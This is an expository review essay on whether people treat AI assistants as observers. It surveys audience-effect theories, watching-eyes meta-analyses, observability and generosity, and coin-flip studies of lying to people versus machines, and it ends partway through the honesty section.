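# Does perceiving an AI assistant as an observer change human honesty, candor and deliberation?

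## What it means to be observed by an AI assistant

People behave differently when they believe that someone is watching them, a change that psychologists call an audience effect. They may give more, cheat less, keep quiet about things they are ashamed of, or struggle with a task they could manage alone. A perceived observer is anyone or anything that a person believes is noticing their behaviour, whether or not it is. An unplugged security camera, for example, is a perceived observer if shoppers think it works. AI assistants, the conversational programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that people ask for advice, may or may not be perceived observers, and the answer may differ from one kind of behaviour to another.

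Suppose a woman has run up a large credit card debt on clothes and restaurants and has told nobody. When she types the whole story into an AI assistant and asks what to do, who does she think is watching?

Eric So of MIT, with Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang of the University of Chicago, tested cases like hers in experiments, which Vereckey describes in *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing*. In one, 965 people read about a problem such as card debt, caused either by something beyond their control (medical bills) or by something embarrassing (frivolous spending). Most wanted to explain the problem to a human adviser unless the cause was embarrassing. In another, people described an embarrassing money or computer problem of their own to a human or an AI adviser, and were paid more for disclosing more. They justified themselves 33% of the time to the human and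 15% to the AI.

Justifying oneself is a form of impression management, or selecting and slanting what one says to look good, and it makes little sense without an audience. The AI was evidently less of an audience than the human adviser, but it is harder to say whether it was an audience at all. Some of the 15% may have been explaining themselves to the AI, and others to the researchers, who had two reviewers read the answers.

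### Who might be watching

Many users say they don't feel observed by the assistant itself, though it is the obvious candidate because it appears to have a mind that could form an opinion of them. A participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, felt no judgment from the chatbot but said "I can't help but feel judgment when I'm talking to a real person". The participant knew that the real people were not judging, which suggests that feeling observed depends little on what the observer is doing. In Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey respondent was open with an AI about past mistakes "because I know he will not judge me". The word "he" suggests that this respondent treats the AI as a person, but one who will not think badly of them.

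A spouse with the same password, an employer, or staff at the company that runs the service may be able to read a user's conversation with an AI assistant. According to So, an AI adviser loses its appeal if clients worry that a human will eventually see what they wrote. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that some people who share an account soften, omit or delete messages for this reason. Users think about who can see them, but not always for every service. Mothers in *Avoiding Social Judgment, Seeking Privacy* (2026) preferred chatbots to Facebook groups partly because a group's administrators can see who wrote an "anonymous" post, and one mother thought AI had no such problem.

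The remaining audience is future software. Some assistants keep notes from one conversation to use in the next, and some companies train new models on users' chats. *Beyond Judgment* (2026), on maternal mental health, credits chatbots with freeing users from the worry that their words "will be remembered, shared, or used against them". Many users do feel this freedom, but the worry is reasonable with any service that stores its chats. A future system is an unusual observer because nobody is there to think badly of the woman with the debt, but her confession could still resurface in a later conversation or shape what a company offers her.

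These audiences are easy to confuse in an experiment. If people confess more to a chatbot than to a person, the cause could be something about the chatbot or the absence of the person. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tried to separate responses to the machine from responses to the humans behind it. All participants had the same interaction with a computer, but some were told they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The label changed their responses, which it should not have done if people always had the programmer in mind. Responses also differed in a second version, which replaced the programmer with an imagined person elsewhere on the network. Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer as a source in its own right. Their participants were using the computers of 2000, however,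 and people who now assume that everything is online may more readily think of the humans behind the machine.

### Four behaviours that an observer can move

Honesty means not stating falsehoods. Researchers measure it in situations where people can gain by lying, for instance by letting them roll a die in private and paying them according to the number they report. Candor, which researchers often call self-disclosure, means volunteering true information that is unflattering or private. The woman with the debt would be honest but not candid if everything she wrote to an adviser was true but she left out where the money went.

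A prosocial display is generous or fair behaviour that is stronger when others can see it. Deliberation is effortful thinking, which includes weighing reasons, testing ideas and changing one's mind.

An observer may affect honesty, candor, generosity and deliberation differently. People should lie less when someone might catch them, but they should also confess less when someone might judge them. Generosity earns credit only from those who see it, so being observed should encourage it. Deliberation could improve or worsen, because an audience gives people a reason to prepare better arguments, but also to hide half-formed ones or defend a position long after it stops seeming right. A machine that people do not experience as an observer could therefore draw out both more confessions and more lies.

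### How an observer changes behaviour

Part of the effect comes from social image concern, which is caring what an observer thinks even when nothing else is at stake. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, isolated this concern in an online experiment. Participants disregarded advice from an AI because they worried about how taking it would make them look, and they did worse at their task as a result, even though nobody's opinion of them affected their pay. Social image concern requires an observer that can form an opinion of the person, or that the person believes can.

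Evaluation apprehension, unease about being judged, also requires a judge. Image concern can push people to show off, while apprehension mostly holds them back. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had used conversational AI during a mental health crisis, 33% of survey respondents said they had turned to it because they feared being judged by the people they might have gone to instead. Among people who ask AI about money, the share who cite embarrassment depends heavily on how the question is worded. Fortune (2025) reported that three in four people who had used AI for financial advice said it let them ask questions they were too embarrassed to ask others. In a Harris Poll for the finance company NerdWallet, 12% of the 496 people who had asked a chatbot about their finances gave embarrassment about asking a real person as a reason, and 28% wanted a non-judgmental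 response. Agreeing with a ready-made statement is easier than picking it as one's reason, which may explain much of the gap. All these respondents had already chosen a chatbot, so the figures leave out anyone who stayed away because typing to a machine felt like being judged.

Fear of practical consequences requires only a record that somebody could later act on. If the woman thinks a lender might obtain the chat, she will hold back whether or not the assistant has opinions, even if she finds it entirely kind. Deleting the conversation might calm this fear, but it would not help someone who winced at the assistant's reply. In DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a survey by a company that sells privacy tools, a third of chatbot users said they tell chatbots things they keep from other people. Many users seem either to care more about a human's opinion than about the record or not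 to think about the record.

Finally, an observer can distract people or put them on alert by taking up their attention, even if it neither judges nor records them. The classic finding in social psychology is that people do better on well-practised tasks in front of an audience and worse on unfamiliar ones. Believing that the observer is human seems to matter. In an experiment by Hoyt, Blascovich and Swinth, described by von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues in *It doesn't matter what you are!* (2010), people did worse on an untrained task in virtual reality when they believed a human, rather than a computer, controlled the figure in front of them. The expected improvement on well-trained tasks did not appear. Okita, Bailenson and Schwartz, in *Mere Belief in Social Action Improves Complex Learning*, found that belief can also help. Their participants studied a passage on how fever works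 and then met a figure in virtual reality, and they learned more when they believed the encounter was social.

### Two theories of machines as company

Two theories differ on whether software can take the place of the judging mind. The older one is "computers are social actors", or CASA. Clifford Nass and his co-workers argued that people apply the social rules they follow with one another to computers. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed experiments in which people applied those rules, including politeness, without considering whether they made sense. The participants knew they were using a machine and denied treating it as anything else. Byron Reeves and Nass argued that human brains evolved when only humans behaved socially, so a social cue sets off a social response before any reflection. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) still presents CASA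 as a foundation of the field. On this view, the woman with the debt will feel some pressure to look respectable in front of the assistant, whatever she believes about it.

The psychologist Jim Blascovich proposed a rival theory, the threshold model of social influence, for figures in virtual reality. Researchers in that field call a figure an avatar if the user believes a real person is behind it and an agent if the user believes a program is. Blascovich and Beall (2010) write in *Digital Immersive Virtual Environments and Instructional Computing* that social influence begins once the degree to which the user believes the figure has a mind and the realism of its communication together cross a threshold. An agent therefore needs nearly perfect realism to influence the user, while even a crude avatar can do so.

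The threshold applies to deliberate responses but not to reflexes, so people flinch from a virtual punch no matter who they think threw it. The more a situation matters to a person's own goals, the more realistic an agent must be to influence what that person consciously does. Deciding how much to admit about a debt is both deliberate and important, so the model predicts that a program known to be a program will exert little social pressure on the decision. However, by realism Blascovich and Beall mainly meant realistic movement, such as gestures and gaze. A text assistant has no body but writes like a person, so it is unclear where it belongs on their scale.

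Von der Pütten and colleagues tested the theories against each other with 83 adults from the Los Angeles area. An animated woman on a screen asked each of them personal questions, including one about the biggest disappointment of their life. Everyone faced the same software, but the researchers told half that another participant was controlling the figure and half that it was a program. The figure nodded while some people spoke and only stared at the others. Nodding almost doubled how much people said, from an average of 119 words to 226. People's beliefs about the figure changed only one outcome, with those who thought it was a program feeling slightly more scared or ashamed afterward. Neither the belief nor the nodding affected how intimate the answers were. The researchers interpreted these results as support for a version of CASA in which more human-like cues bring stronger responses.

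A more recent experiment, *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* (2026), points the other way. Participants' social responses were weakest to a figure that a program always controlled and strongest to one that a person always controlled. When control switched between the program and a person during the encounter, responses depended on how much of the encounter the person controlled and when. Both what participants believed about the figure and how it behaved seem to have mattered, as the threshold model predicts.

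### Reading the experiments

Effect sizes and sample sizes explain some of this disagreement. An effect size measures how large a difference is, not how sure one can be that it exists. The common versions, Cohen's d and Hedges' g, divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Smaller effects take more people to detect. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect requires 128 participants in two groups of 64. Von der Pütten and colleagues had about 20 in each of four groups, enough to detect large effects but few smaller ones.

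They also tested about 20 outcomes. The usual cut-off lets one comparison in twenty come out positive by luck, so a single positive result is roughly what chance alone would give. The standard protection is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before collecting data, so that readers can tell a prediction from a pattern noticed afterwards.

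Heyselaar failed to replicate the 1994 CASA experiment in which people rated a computer more kindly when that same computer asked for the rating. The original comparison, with 20 people, showed a large difference, but the rerun with 132 gave an effect size of −0.03. The original result may have been a fluke, or, as Heyselaar thinks, people may have changed since then. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* is consistent with the second explanation, reporting the effect in adults aged 43 to 51 but not in those under 30. Either explanation counts against CASA's claim that the response is automatic and universal.

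*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 146 studies comparing a machine partner with a human partner that performed equally well. People behaved less generously and helpfully towards machines (g = −0.65), which means that the average person facing a machine did less for their partner than roughly three in four people facing a human. They were about as candid with machines as with humans. The average difference in self-disclosure was g = 0.03, and the data were about eleven times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one.

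These averages do not directly measure the effect of being observed, because the machines were partners. Many of the generosity results come from dictator games, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must take what is offered. People may give less to a program in that position only because they think it has no use for money. This does not tell us whether they would give less to a human stranger while a program watched. Hoyt, Blascovich and Swinth came closer to that question, since their figures only watched. An assistant is usually both partner and observer. The woman with the debt is telling her story to the same program that might be judging her. To separate the two roles, an experimenter has to keep the recipient the same and change only who is watching.

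## Generosity in front of eyes, people and machines

In the dictator game, one person, the dictator, decides how to divide money with a stranger who normally never learns who sent it. Dictators face no penalty for keeping it all, yet many give. Some give because they care about the stranger. Others would feel mean if anyone knew they had kept everything, so an observer should matter a good deal to them. An experimenter can test this by changing who is watching while keeping the recipient the same.

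Haley and Fessler (2005), in *Nobody's watching?*, tested whether minimal cues of being observed affect generosity. They ran five dictator games on computers, with stylised eyespots on the background of some screens. Players were equally anonymous in every game, but almost twice as many gave money when the screen displayed eyespots. Some players also wore earmuffs, because the sounds of other people are another cue to being observed. Giving seemed to drop with the earmuffs on, but the drop was small enough to be chance. Psychologists call the claimed effect of pictures of eyes on behaviour the watching-eyes effect.

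Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006), in *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting*, tested the idea outside the laboratory. The 48 members of the psychology division at Newcastle University paid for hot drinks through an honesty box, an unattended box below a price list (30p for tea, 50p for coffee, 10p for milk). For ten weeks the researchers changed the banner on the price list weekly, alternating a pair of eyes with a picture of flowers. They could not tell who paid, so they divided each week's money by the litres of milk the division had used. People paid 42p a litre in the weeks with eyes and 15p in the weeks with flowers, a ratio of 2.76. Takings rose at every change to eyes and fell at every change to flowers. Because a litre of milk goes into many cups and even 42p is less than the price of one coffee, most drinks must have gone unpaid in both kinds of week.

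### Why a picture might work

The usual explanation is evolutionary. Others avoid people who are known not to cooperate, which harms those people over a lifetime. Ernest-Jones, Nettle and Bateson (2011) argued that if reputation and punishment shaped the psychology of cooperation, that psychology should be highly sensitive to any sign of an observer. Eyes are about the simplest such sign, and Bateson and her co-authors pointed out that the brain has cells that respond selectively to faces and eyes. A photocopied pair of eyes might therefore trigger concern for reputation automatically, even in a person who knows that nobody is there. Terence Burnham and Brian Hare, who ran some of the earliest eye experiments, called this the evolutionary legacy hypothesis.

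This account closely resembles the "computers are social actors" theory, in which a social cue also triggers a social response before any reflection. If it is right, a face on the screen would be enough to make an assistant count as an observer, even if the assistant had no mind or memory.

There is little evidence that eyes make people feel watched, as the hypothesis predicts. According to *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?* (Dear, Dutton and Fox, 2019), the best evidence comes from Stefan Pfattheicher and Johannes Keller, who asked people to imagine walking down a busy corridor in an embarrassing T-shirt. Those who answered on a page with eyes in the header thought that more passers-by would notice. But when researchers have asked players after a dictator game how anonymous or observed they felt, the eyes have made no difference. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that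 the response is unconscious and would not show up in a questionnaire. That may be so, but then the only evidence for the mechanism is the giving itself.

Another reading of the giving is that being watched makes gifts less extreme rather than larger. In *The watching eyes effect in the Dictator Game*, Nettle, Harper and colleagues (2013) gave 118 students £5 each in a cubicle with a notice about not eating or drinking, decorated with either a pair of eyes or the university's logo. With the eyes, 80% gave something, against 63% with the logo, but the average gift was the same. Only 9% gave away more than half of their money with the eyes, against 22% with the logo, a difference just short of statistical significance. Nettle and his co-authors suggested that people who feel watched avoid extremes because it is to their advantage to look neither mean nor foolishly generous.

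Work by Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley, which Dear and colleagues describe, fits that reading. Their participants judged a man called Tom as warmer if he paid the suggested amount for a charity concert ticket than if he paid less, but no warmer if he paid more. On this account, an observer, whether a person or a picture, pushes people towards whatever behaviour counts as normal, which may leave average generosity unchanged.

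### Attempts to repeat the result

Carbon and Hesslinger (2011), in *Bateson et al.’s (2006) Cues-of-Being-Watched Paradigm Revisited*, reanalysed the coffee-room data. There were only ten weekly totals, so nobody can tell whether many people paid a little more or one person paid a lot. The banners alternated in a fixed order, whereas a random order would have guarded against other fortnightly patterns. Takings also varied far more in the weeks with eyes, which the original analysis had not allowed for. Correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.054, just above the usual cut-off, though a simpler test that does not assume equal variance was still significant (p = 0.016). They also asked 13 people to rate the pictures. Weekly takings were higher when the picture seemed to observe the viewer more, but also when it looked more frightening.

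Their own experiment was further from the original than the paper's title suggests. They printed eyes or flowers on a questionnaire and asked 138 students how likely they would be to do things like lend a classmate their notes or support a neighbour who had lost her job. The eyes changed none of the answers. Because the students only said what they would do, this tells us little about honesty boxes.

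Fehr and Schneider (2007; a version was published in 2010 as *Eyes are on us, but nobody cares*) used a trust game, in which one player decides whether to hand money to another, the trustee, who can then return some of it or keep it. Showing trustees a pair of eyes while they made this decision did not change their behaviour. Raihani and Bshary (2012), in *A positive effect of flowers rather than eye images*, ran a dictator game over the internet with players from different cultures and also reported that eyes did not raise giving.

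*No effect of ‘watching eyes’* (Rotella, Sparks and colleagues, 2021) reports the most informative failure, because it tested a real audience as well as images of eyes. Groups of four to six Canadian students sat at computers, and each divided $10 with another participant. Roughly a third played with a blank screen. Others saw eyespots on the screen, which appeared only just before the decision because an earlier experiment by two of the team had found that the effect fades with exposure. The rest played in public. They wore numbered lanyards, and the experimenter told them that every decision would be written on a whiteboard next to the player's number at the end of the session. Rotella's team preregistered the prediction that students would give most in public, less with eyes and least with a blank screen.

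The 355 students gave $4.06 on average, and the three conditions did not differ reliably. On a seven-point scale, agreement that someone was watching the amount given averaged 3.64 in public, 2.74 with a blank screen and 2.39 with eyes. So the whiteboard made students feel more watched without making them give reliably more, and the eyes did not increase either. Students may have had little room to give more, since half is the natural limit in a dictator game and 54% of those who played in private already gave half. In public 62% did, which is in the expected direction but could easily be chance. Another reason may be that the decision had no later consequences, since the others in the group saw it only once the game was over.

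The newest test is *Revisiting the Watching-Eyes Effect in the Ultimatum Game* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Chinese participants made their decisions online, on pages showing either the Eye of Horus, an ancient Egyptian symbol, or a cloud. In a study of 260 people, proposers offered an average of 5.56 of their 10 yuan with the eye and 5.52 with the cloud. In a further study of 256 people, 75% of proposers offered exactly half with the eye and 89% with the cloud, so any effect was the opposite of the one expected. Responders in the first study rejected about 8% of unequal offers with either picture. A stylised symbol with a cover story about its meaning may be a weak substitute for a pair of eyes, although the spots that started this line of research were also stylised.

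### Four meta-analyses and their disagreement

Single experiments of this size cannot settle much if the effect is small, so several teams have pooled the results. They reached opposite conclusions.

Nettle and colleagues combined the seven dictator-game studies published up to 2013, including their own, for a total of 887 people. The average gift did not change, but 79.4% of people gave something with eyes and 73.4% without. The odds of giving, meaning the number of people who gave divided by the number who did not, were 1.39 times as high with eyes.

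Stefanie Northover and colleagues then published two larger meta-analyses in 2017, which Fradera (2016) summarised in *Two meta-analyses find no evidence that “Big Brother” eyes boost generosity*. One covered average gifts in 26 experiments with 2,700 people, and the effect was 0.03. The other covered the share of people who gave anything in 27 experiments with nearly 20,000 people, and the effect was 0.13. Northover's team concluded that scepticism was warranted.

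Dear and colleagues pooled 15 experiments with 2,035 people on bad behaviour, such as littering, cheating and bicycle theft, rather than generosity. They reported that eyes cut the risk of such behaviour by 35%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How do eye cues affect behaviors?*, combined 216 effects from 91 articles on every kind of behaviour and found a small but significant effect overall. The effect on how much people did something was g = 0.117.

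| Meta-analysis | What went in | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettle and colleagues, 2013 | 7 published dictator-game studies, 887 people | Average gift | d = 0.04, not significant |
| | | Giving anything | Odds ratio 1.39 |
| Northover and colleagues, 2017 | 26 generosity experiments, 2,700 people | Average gift | 0.03, not significant |
| | 27 generosity experiments, nearly 20,000 people | Giving anything | 0.13, not significant |
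| Dear and colleagues, 2019 | 15 experiments on antisocial behaviour, 2,035 people | Misbehaving | Odds ratio 0.65 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 91 articles, 216 effects, all behaviours | Amount | g = 0.117 |
| | | Share of people who act | Log odds ratio 0.231 |

Some of the disagreement goes away once the figures are on the same scale. Wang's 0.231 is the logarithm of an odds ratio of 1.26. If Northover's 0.13 is also a logarithm, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, it corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.14. If 73% of people give something when no eyes are present, an odds ratio of 1.14 would raise that to about 76%, 1.26 to 77%, and Nettle's 1.39 to 79%. The margin of error around Nettle's estimate ran from 1.02 to 1.91, which includes both later estimates. All three teams could be looking at the same small effect, or at none, and they disagree mostly about whether to call it zero.

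If the true effect is as small as Wang's g of 0.117, an experiment needs about 1,150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. None of the laboratory studies above came near that. Rotella's team had a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the study they copied, but they would usually have missed one this small. Their failure to find an effect is evidence against the large early results, but much weaker evidence against a three-point rise in the number of givers.

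The teams also included different studies. Nettle's group pooled the players from all seven experiments as though they had taken part in one. Almost a third of those players came from Raihani and Bshary, who had reported that eyes did not increase giving. They had not tested whether more people gave something, and when Nettle's group did, they found that 90% gave with eyes and 80% gave in the plain control group. A third group in that study saw flowers, and adding them to the controls makes the difference no longer significant. Northover's team included two experiments that Masanori Takezawa and a colleague had run in the dark, where Dear and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect anyone to feel watched. Dear's team also objected to including a study whose designers had predicted that eyes would raise giving only towards members of one's own group. These are fair points, but a few small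 studies among 26 can't account for an average so close to zero.

The difference in outcome explains more. Dear and colleagues argued that being seen to behave badly always harms a reputation, while being seen to be generous helps only up to a point, so eyes should deter bad behaviour more reliably than they encourage generosity. Their figure of 35% is a reduction in odds, which is larger than the reduction in risk when the behaviour is common. If 36% of people drop litter, an odds ratio of 0.65 brings that down to 27%, a cut of about a quarter. The figure also depends on how the results are averaged. When the analysis included three experiments whose signs also carried words such as "We're watching you", one standard method gave a reduction of 12% and another gave 35%.

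The pooled reduction in misbehaviour comes mainly from littering. People littered less when eyes were present in all five littering experiments, though only barely in one. In the four experiments on lying and cheating, the eyes made no reliable difference.

Publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results over null ones, could inflate any of these estimates. Nettle's group used only published studies and did not correct for it. Dear and colleagues searched for unpublished work, found four additional studies and ran several statistical checks, most of which showed no sign of a problem. One check, meant to shrink inflated estimates, produced an effect about seven times larger than the original. This suggests that the method does not suit these data, and Dear's team warned against relying on it. Their table also lists several probabilities greater than 1, an arithmetic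 error that does not affect the pooled estimate. Wang and colleagues included master's theses and found no significant difference between published and unpublished results, which is the most reassuring evidence on this point.

### Nettle's defence of the coffee room

In a blog post, *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* (2022), Nettle responded to two books that cited the coffee-room experiment as a cute finding that had failed to replicate. He objected that nobody had tried to replicate it. The original showed an effect on a real task, among people who did not know they were in an experiment, in a place where few people were around to watch and few paid anyway. Almost all of the failures came from artificial games whose players knew a researcher was studying them, so a poster could hardly add much to their feeling of being watched. Most of these players were also generous before any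 eyes appeared.

Much of the evidence above supports Nettle. In Rotella's experiment, more than half of the players were already giving as much as the game leads anyone to expect, and even those who played anonymously reported feeling somewhat observed. The field experiments on litter support the effect better than the games do. In the café that Ernest-Jones and her co-authors studied, 19% of people left litter when the posters had eyes and 36% when they did not. Two later experiments from the same group found 5% against 17% and 14% against 26%, and a master's student elsewhere found 47% against 54%. One litter study, also by the Newcastle group, failed to find an effect, with 26% against 28%. Francey and Bergmüller (2012), in *Images of Eyes Enhance Investments in a Real-Life Public Good*, also found an effect outside the laboratory. They suggested another reason why games fail to show one: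 a player thinking about what the other player will do has little attention left for a picture.

In a study similar to the coffee room one, Thomas Brudermann and colleagues (2015) tested images of eyes on honesty boxes for newspapers. Both Rotella's team and Dear's count it among the failures to find an effect. Dear's meta-analysis excluded this study and the coffee room study because the money in an honesty box does not show whether more people paid or the same people paid more.

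Nettle also counts a campaign by the charity Keep Britain Tidy as a success. The charity put up posters of eyes to stop people leaving dog mess. Fouling fell where the posters were, but Dear and colleagues found that it fell by about as much in neighbouring places without posters, with both drops between 44% and 50%. The posters may have affected the neighbouring places too, which would make them a poor comparison, or the posters may have done nothing. In an experiment on bicycle theft by Nettle and two colleagues, thefts fell from 39 to 15 where they put up signs with eyes and a police logo, but rose from 31 to 51 elsewhere, so some thieves may have moved to places without signs.

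Two general findings also count against the defence. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect between types of experiment, which counts directly against it if their categories separate field studies from laboratory ones, as they probably do. Being observed by real people, as opposed to pictures, also has a larger effect in the laboratory than outside it, which would be unexpected if laboratory participants already felt as watched as they could.

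Images of eyes may well reduce littering a little in quiet places, but there is no good reason to expect them to make people more generous in a game. Someone typing to a chatbot alone at night is more like Nettle's coffee drinkers than Rotella's students, because there is no experimenter and no one else in sight. However, the effect of eye images is far weaker than the theory's supporters first thought, and it has been smallest in the tasks most like making a deliberate choice at a computer.

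### When the observer is real

Pictures of eyes are a poor guide to how people behave in front of a real audience. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, pooled 134 effects from 117 papers, covering 788,164 people in experiments on charitable giving, blood donation, volunteering, voting and economic games. People were more generous or helpful when they were observable (r = 0.141, or a Cohen's d of about 0.28). This effect is small but more than twice Wang's estimate for eyes. The pooled experiments included some that used eye images, so the effect of real observers alone is probably a little larger.

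In their analysis, experiments in which somebody was present only to watch had larger effects than those that merely gave participants the impression of being watched. Effects were also larger in repeated games than in single ones, and larger in games about contributing to a common pool than in games where two people divide a sum, such as the dictator game. Even real observers therefore have a relatively small effect in the dictator game, which researchers have used more than any other game to test the effect of eyes.

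The most useful of these conditions is whether the decision has later consequences for the participant. The correlation was 0.25 when participants expected their behaviour to influence how others would treat them later in the experiment, and 0.12 when they did not. This is what one would expect if people give in public largely to earn something, such as trust or a partner in the next round. Concern for social image may explain some of the remaining correlation.

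Real observers do not always make people more generous, however. Rotella's whiteboard did not raise giving. In *Green when seen?* (Lange, Brick and Dewitte, 2020), participants chose repeatedly between shortening a dull laboratory session and saving electricity that a bank of LED lights would otherwise waste. Being watched did not make them save more. The study was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before data collection, so there was little incentive to hide a null result. Saving electricity took up participants' own time, and the environment is a more distant beneficiary than a fellow student. Either could explain why the audience made no difference.

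Most assistants can do little to reward a generous user or punish a mean one, and users have no reason to build a reputation with an assistant that forgets each conversation. The lower figure of 0.12 therefore seems a reasonable ceiling for such an assistant's influence, even if people fully accepted it as an observer. An assistant that remembers its users and acts on what it remembers would be closer to the consequential cases.

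### Machines as recipients

Many more experiments have compared how people behave towards machines and towards other people than have used a machine as the audience. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 162 such comparisons, but their estimate of the gap in prosocial behaviour (g = −0.65, with a margin from −0.82 to −0.48) comes from only nine studies. Their results are unusually consistent. Besides dictator games, the nine studies include joint tasks that measure how far someone adjusts to a partner's point of view. A wider category they called moral engagement, which includes feeling guilty and intending to act morally, showed a smaller gap of −0.38 across eight studies. Zhou's team checked for publication bias only where they had at least ten studies, so they checked neither result.

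Other economic behaviour hardly changed. In 13 studies of strategic games, in which each player must anticipate the other's moves, the gap was −0.09, which was indistinguishable from zero. In 18 studies of behavioural trust, such as relying on a partner when the outcome is uncertain, it was −0.02. Self-disclosure showed no gap either, at 0.03. So people seem to treat machines much as they treat people, except when deciding whether to do the other party a kindness. Zhou and colleagues concluded that people value machines for what they can do and not for their own sake.

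That conclusion is about machines as recipients, and the −0.65 could come out the same whether or not people also felt watched by them.

Some of the results from Zhou's team do bear on observers, because people must see something as an agent before they can think it is forming opinions. Participants attributed less agency, the capacity to act intentionally, to machines than to people (g = −0.71). The gap was very large when they met face to face (−1.25), but smaller and not statistically significant when they communicated through a computer (−0.37). Those averages come from four and seven studies respectively, so they are rough. But text on a screen, which is how most people encounter an assistant, seems to hide much of what makes a machine seem less of an agent.

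People also had a weaker sense that a machine partner was really "there" (a modest −0.28), though Zhou's team cautioned that this figure is sensitive to how missing results are treated. They held machines less responsible for what happened, but the gap was clear only when participants imagined the encounter from a written description (−0.63). When they actually interacted with the machine, the gap was −0.19 and could have been chance. Surveys that ask people to imagine being judged by an AI may likewise make the machine seem less like a real partner than it does in conversation.

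Few experiments have used the ideal design, with a human recipient and an artificial onlooker. The nearest in Wang's meta-analysis is by Atsushi Kimura and colleagues (2014), who reported that a computer-generated shop clerk made customers more inclined to buy ethical products in a shop without staff. The study measured only what customers intended to buy, which cost them nothing. Most other work on machines as onlookers, some of it with robots standing guard, has measured cheating, where people worry about being caught as well as about looking bad.

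### Machines as learners

An AI can also affect generosity by learning from people's choices. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool (2024) had people play the ultimatum game as responders, who accept or reject another player's offer to split money. Participants who were told that their answers would train an AI to make offers rejected unfair offers more often than the others did, giving up money to teach it to make fair ones. They did this even when they would never face the AI they were training. They also kept rejecting more unfair offers in a later session, after the researchers told them that their answers would no longer train an AI.

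Being watched can't easily explain all of this. Someone who wants to impress an observer has no particular reason to do so at a cost to both players, and the eyes in Lv's study had no such effect on responders. Participants seem to have thought about how the AI would later affect other people, so training it was a decision with consequences for strangers. Some may also have wanted to look principled to the researchers, who would see the same answers. Treiman's design can't fully separate the two motives, but the habit persisted after the training ended, which suggests that neither motive had to be active for the behaviour to continue.

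The participants' beliefs about how their data would be used were enough to change their behavior, even without a face, name or voice. Users of commercial assistants often hold a similar belief, since some companies do train new models on their customers' chats. Someone with this in mind may behave a little better than usual, whether or not the assistant feels like a social presence. Researchers who treat chat logs as a record of how people behave in private would then overestimate how fair-minded those people are.

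## Lying for money to a person or a machine

In the dictator game, a researcher can see what each player gave. Lies are harder to study, because people may tell the truth only because they think a researcher could catch them. Economists therefore give people a chance to lie that nobody can trace to them, then estimate how much the whole group lied.

### Measuring lies that nobody can catch

In the coin-flip task, participants toss a coin ten times in private and report each result. A table shows them beforehand whether heads or tails pays on each toss. Nobody else can tell whether a participant who reports eight wins was lucky or lied. But a hundred honest participants would report about 500 wins in 1,000 tosses, so if a group of that size reports 600, some of its members have almost certainly lied.

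The amount of lying follows from r, the share of tosses that the group reports as wins. About half of all tosses really do win, and people report those truthfully, assuming that nobody lies to earn less. The other half lose, and people misreport some fraction of them, c, as wins. So r = ½ + ½c, which rearranges to

c = 2r − 1

This fraction c is the cheating rate. A group that reports 50% wins has a cheating rate of zero, and a group that reports 60% has a rate of 20%.

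The rate measures the share of tosses misreported, not the share of people who cheat. A rate of 20% could mean that one person in five claims to have won every toss, or that everybody reports one of their five losing tosses as a win. The formula also doubles any error in r, so a margin of ±4 points on reported wins becomes ±8 points on the cheating rate. Groups of fewer than a hundred therefore give rough figures.

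### A person, a form and a recorded voice

Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, used this task to test whether people lie more to machines than to people. An earlier version circulated from 2018 as a working paper by Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, and the data for the main experiment are from 2013 and 2014.

The participants were 468 students in Zurich who took part remotely, typically from home. Each winning toss paid 2 Swiss francs (about $2), so a student could earn up to 20 francs in about 15 minutes. An experimenter first contacted every student on Skype, a program for calls and messages. The students then tossed their coins, wrote down the results and reported them when they were ready. One group reported to the experimenter in a voice call and another in a text chat. A third group filled in an online form, and a fourth called an automated system that played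 recordings of the experimenters asking for each result. All the students reported only "heads" or "tails" for each toss, and they knew that nobody would ask them questions about it.

| How students reported | Students | Reported wins (r) | Cheating rate (c) | 95% range for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a person, 2013 | 85 | 53.5% | 7.0% | 0–14% |
| Call to a person, 2014 | 67 | 54.0% | 8.0% | 1–15% |
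| Text chat with a person, 2013 | 86 | 55.9% | 11.8% | 5–19% |
| Online form, 2013 | 86 | 62.0% | 24.0% | 16–32% |
| Online form, 2014 | 75 | 61.3% | 22.6% | 13–32% |
| Recorded voice, 2014 | 69 | 60.1% | 20.2% | 11–29% |

Over both years the cheating rate was 7.6% for calls to a person and 23.4% for the form, about three times as high. The gap of about 16 points is more reliable than the ratio, because the rate for calls is close to zero and a small error in it would change the ratio a lot. The gap persisted when the researchers repeated both conditions a year later with new students.

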